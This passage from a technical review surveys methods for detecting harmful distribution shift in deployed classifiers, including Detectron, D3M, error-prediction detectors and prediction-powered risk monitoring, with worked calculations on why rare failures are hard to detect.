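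The study also altered the images themselves, applying ten kinds of change, such as blur, noise, rotation and higher brightness, at three strengths each. Across both models, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit test in 52%. With no shift, each test raised alarms on 3% to 7% of samples. In a typical case, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions with no effect on the five logits, compared with 99.5% for a change in a random direction. The image changes therefore affected the logits more than random changes would, but most of what the feature test could detect still had no effect on them.

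### Which signals predicted harm

Badea and colleagues then tested whether the size of a signal predicts the size of the harm. They measured harm mainly by the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the true answer, coded as 0 or 1. For each signal, they fitted a simple formula to nine kinds of image change in one model and used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other model.

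The table gives the average prediction error, divided by the error from always predicting the average harm of the nine fitted kinds. Values below 1 mean the signal helped. AUC is the probability that an image with a disease gets a higher score than one without it. F1 measures the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions at a fixed threshold.

| Signal | Harm to Brier score | Harm to AUC | Harm to F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
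| Features, difference in means | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Features, MMD | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Logits, difference in means | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Logits, MMD | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Probabilities, difference in means | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Probabilities, MMD | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The difference in mean probabilities was the best predictor of harm to the Brier score and the worst predictor of harm to AUC and F1. If a shift raises every predicted probability, the Brier score can get worse while the ranking of the images, and hence the AUC, stays the same. The difference in means and the Brier score are also both calculated from the probabilities, which helps explain why they are so closely related. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a signal. In 22 of the 60 cases, the shift even reduced one type of error, the gap between predicted probabilities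 and actual frequencies.

The models were weak. Before the experiment, Badea and colleagues had required an AUC of at least 0.75, but they kept the two classifiers even though these reached only 0.73 and 0.71. The two further models each reached 0.77. In those models, too, the interventions that left outputs unchanged always set off the feature test and never the logit test. But the feature signals now predicted harm to the Brier score fairly well, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.59 compared with 0.40 for the mean probabilities. Harmless alarms are possible whatever the quality of the model, because this follows from algebra, but the ranking of the signals might change with a better model or with real differences between hospitals.

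### Training classifiers to disagree

One way to look for harm without labels is to check whether the training data determine the right answer for new inputs. If several classifiers fit the training data equally well but disagree on production inputs, at least one of them must be wrong there, and the deployed model may be among those that are wrong.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron. It needs the deployed model, its labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled production inputs:

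1. Train a new classifier to give the correct labels on the training data and to disagree with the deployed model on the production inputs.
2. Remove the production inputs on which it disagrees, and train another classifier on the rest, up to five in total.
3. Record the share of production inputs on which any of them disagreed.
4. Repeat the procedure on 100 reference samples of the same size, and raise an alarm if the production share exceeds the 95th percentile of the reference shares.

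The training loss weights disagreement so lightly that disagreeing on the whole production batch counts for less than one more correct answer on the training data. A second version of the test measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are about each input, then uses a KS test to compare these values between the production and reference data.

The table shows detection rates at the 5% level for the second version and three general shift detectors, with 10 and 50 production inputs. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of images in the style of CIFAR-10. The Camelyon17 tissue images and the heart disease records each come from several hospitals.

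| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on classifier outputs | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% | 13% | 46% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 15% | 98% |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% | 9% | 27% |
| Detectron | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

Detectron was much more sensitive with very small batches. However, all three shifts made the deployed models less accurate, so the experiment does not show whether Detectron ignores harmless shifts. Its guarantee does not cover harmless shifts either. The threshold gives a 5% false alarm rate when nothing has shifted, and the theorem shows that unusually high disagreement implies a shift, but not that the model has become less accurate.

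The test can also miss harmful shifts. The new classifiers come from the same model family as the deployed one, and Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test can fail if that family is poorly specified. If every classifier in the family that fits the training data makes the same mistake on the new inputs, none disagrees with the deployed one, and the test raises no alarm.

### A correction to the training loss

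Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a mistake in the loss that Detectron uses for disagreement. The loss rewards a classifier for spreading its probability evenly over all the classes that the deployed model did not choose. Suppose that, in some region of inputs, agreement has weight a in the loss and disagreement has weight b. The classifier ought to disagree whenever b is larger than a. With K classes, the loss is lowest when the deployed model's answer has probability

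a/(a + b),

and each of the other classes has probability b/((K − 1)(a + b)). The deployed model's answer therefore remains the most likely one unless b is more than K − 1 times a. With ten classes, disagreement needs more than nine times the weight of agreement, even with unlimited training data.

Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that lowers the probability of the deployed model's answer without specifying how to divide the rest among the other classes. They tested it on heart disease records with five levels of severity. The probability that a shifted batch scored higher than an unshifted one rose from 82% to 91% with ten production inputs, and from 91% to 98% with 20. Their loss is equivalent to Detectron's when there are only two classes, so the correction does not affect Detectron's original results on Camelyon17 and the heart disease data, which both used two.

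### Disagreement without the training data

Detectron has to keep the training data and train new classifiers for every batch. Nguyen and colleagues avoid both with a method called D3M. During training, D3M learns a probability distribution over the outputs of the model's last layer instead of a single set of outputs. To check a batch, it draws many sets of predictions from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates for batches of reference inputs.

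With 50 production inputs, D3M detected 74% of the shifts on CIFAR-10.1, 99% on Camelyon17 and 69% on the heart disease data. The paper compares these results with those of Detectron and other methods, but D3M ran at a 10% level, while the other methods' figures match those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. The comparison also leaves out the more powerful version of Detectron.

The D3M experiments, unlike the Detectron ones, included a shift that did little harm. A model trained on records from before 2018 to predict deaths in hospital lost almost no accuracy over the following years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. The accuracy of a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 fell clearly when older patients were added in production, and both D3M and the other methods detected the change.

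The theoretical guarantee applies to an idealised version of D3M with two classes and an unchanged relation between inputs and labels. It depends on how often the deployed model disagrees with the other models that fit the training distribution about as well. If none of these models disagrees with it more often in production than on reference inputs, the false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level. If some do, the test detects the shift given enough data, provided the highest disagreement rate in production exceeds the highest rate on reference inputs. This condition can fail when the deployed model is poor, because many models then fit the training data about as well and already disagree with it often on reference inputs. If the condition fails, the test's power stays near the false alarm rate at any sample size.

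### Learning to predict errors

A more direct approach is to train a second model to estimate e(x). In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train this model on labelled reference data and apply it to unlabelled production inputs. Their second models explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, so they use the predictions only to flag inputs that probably have large errors. They set the flagging threshold to catch as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags on the reference data.

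The detector tracks the share of inputs flagged since deployment began and subtracts the share of false flags in the reference data. It raises an alarm when this difference, minus a margin for chance, exceeds an upper limit calculated from the reference data. The margin is valid for all times at once, so the detector can check after every input without accumulating false alarms.

This guarantee requires false flags to be no more common in production than in the reference data, averaged over time. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings, but nobody can check the condition without production labels. If a new camera makes the second model rate easy photographs as difficult, the detector can raise a false alarm. The detector can also miss a harmful shift if the second model rates a new kind of difficult photograph as easy.

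In experiments with artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On natural differences between US states and years in census data, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts and tracking the average detected 1%. Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version on their X-rays and found that it did not predict harm to the Brier score. Their second models explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors, so they do not count the result as evidence against the method.

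### Monitoring risk with a few labels

Labels remove the need for such assumptions. Podkopaev and Ramdas track the model's average loss since deployment and raise an alarm when a lower confidence limit for that loss exceeds an upper confidence limit for the reference loss plus a tolerance. The confidence limits remain valid under any kind of shift, including concept drift.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels this requires. Another model, which can be the deployed model itself, guesses labels for the unlabelled inputs, and a few true labels correct its mistakes:

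estimated loss = loss on unlabelled inputs with guessed labels + (loss on labelled inputs with true labels − loss on the same inputs with guessed labels).

For example, suppose the guessed labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled inputs and 13% on the labelled inputs, where the true rate is 10%. The guesses overstate the error on the labelled inputs by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled inputs is 12% − 3% = 9%. The estimate is correct on average however bad the guesses are. Good guesses make it more precise, and the method can give the guesses less weight if they prove unreliable. The false alarm guarantee holds for any shift and any quality of guesses, but it requires the loss to have a known upper limit and the labelled inputs to be a random sample of production inputs.

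In one experiment, each time step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and image noise gradually increased. The true average loss crossed the tolerated limit at step 600. A monitor that used both kinds of images raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A monitor that used only unlabelled images never raised an alarm. With a language model that answered questions, the loss crossed the limit at step 280, and the combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for the label-only monitor. Adding unlabelled data therefore shortened the delay in both cases, but most of the delay remained.

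Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole deployment. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then 20%, and the tolerance is a rise of two percentage points. The true average since deployment exceeds the limit only after another 250 steps, even before any allowance for chance. The delay also depends on the size of the harm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the expected delay of its detector increases as the rise in average loss gets smaller.

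### Rare failures and average risk

This dependence is a problem for rare inputs, such as the new kind of vehicle that appeared in 0.1% of the roadside camera's photographs. If the model misclassifies every one of those photographs and its error rate was 10% before, the new rate is

0.999 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.1009,

a rise of 0.0009. With 10,000 labelled inputs, the error rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/10,000) = 0.003. The rise is therefore only 0.3 standard errors, and a one-sided test at the 5% level detects it about 9% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, an operator would need about 690,000 labels, even with an exactly known reference error rate. The average error changes by at most the contamination fraction, just like the KS gap and total variation.

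Average error can reveal a rare failure if the model's ordinary errors are just as rare. If the model's earlier error rate had been 0.1% instead of 10%, the same 10,000 labels would contain about ten ordinary errors, and the new vehicle would add ten more. A test on the number of errors would then raise an alarm about 84% of the time.

Methods that don't use labels face similar limits. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the largest increase in disagreement that D3M's theory considers cannot exceed the total variation, which is at most 0.001 here. Their bound on the necessary sample size applies only if this increase is more than twice the deployed model's error rate, so the model must be wrong on less than 0.05% of reference inputs. Even then, the bound grows with the inverse square of the increase, which is at least a million here, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the models.

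If an error estimator flags 10% of ordinary inputs and every photograph of the new vehicle, the share it flags would rise by the same 0.0009. Collecting 690,000 photographs may be practical because they don't need labels, but with that many, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the weather or traffic could have the same effect as the new vehicle. The estimator also has no labelled examples of the vehicle, so it might not flag those photographs.

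Labeling a few inputs doesn't solve the problem if the operator chooses them at random. If the operator labels one in every 16 of 10,000 photographs, that gives 625 labeled photographs, and more than half the time none of them shows the new vehicle.

### Weighting errors and monitoring dangerous regions

One remedy is to weight errors by their consequences. If misclassifying the new vehicle counts 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the average weighted error doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. A single such misclassification among 10,000 labelled photographs adds 0.01 to the average, more than three times the standard error when nothing has shifted. The operator would almost certainly detect the failure after labelling all 10,000.

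Giving serious errors large weights is a problem for monitors that need an upper limit on the loss. If the loss must lie between 0 and 1, a serious error counts as 1 and an ordinary error as 0.01, so the average loss rises from 0.001 to 0.002. Hoeffding's inequality gives a standard margin for chance that reflects the range of the loss but not its observed variation. For 10,000 labels at the 5% level, this margin is about 0.012, 12 times the rise. Margins that adapt to the observed variation, like those that Zhang, Cai and colleagues use in production, are narrower, but they must also allow for a few very serious errors occurring by chance.

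Another remedy is to monitor dangerous inputs separately. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for detecting toxic messages, monitors a region of harmful content as well as drift in the whole distribution, because the whole distribution can drift without any loss of safety. For the roadside camera, such a region might contain all photographs showing an unusually shaped vehicle.

Suppose this region holds 0.5% of ordinary photographs, or 50 out of 10,000, and the model misclassifies 10% of them. The operator would expect five errors there. If all ten photographs of the new vehicle also fall in the region, the expected number rises to 15. A test that raises an alarm at ten errors has a false alarm rate of about 3% and detects the failure about 93% of the time. It needs only about 60 labels, because the operator can ignore photographs outside the region.

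However, someone has to define the region before the failure occurs. In the SPARKER experiment, for example, the classifier confidently assigned the striped textures to known classes, so a region of low-confidence predictions would have excluded them.
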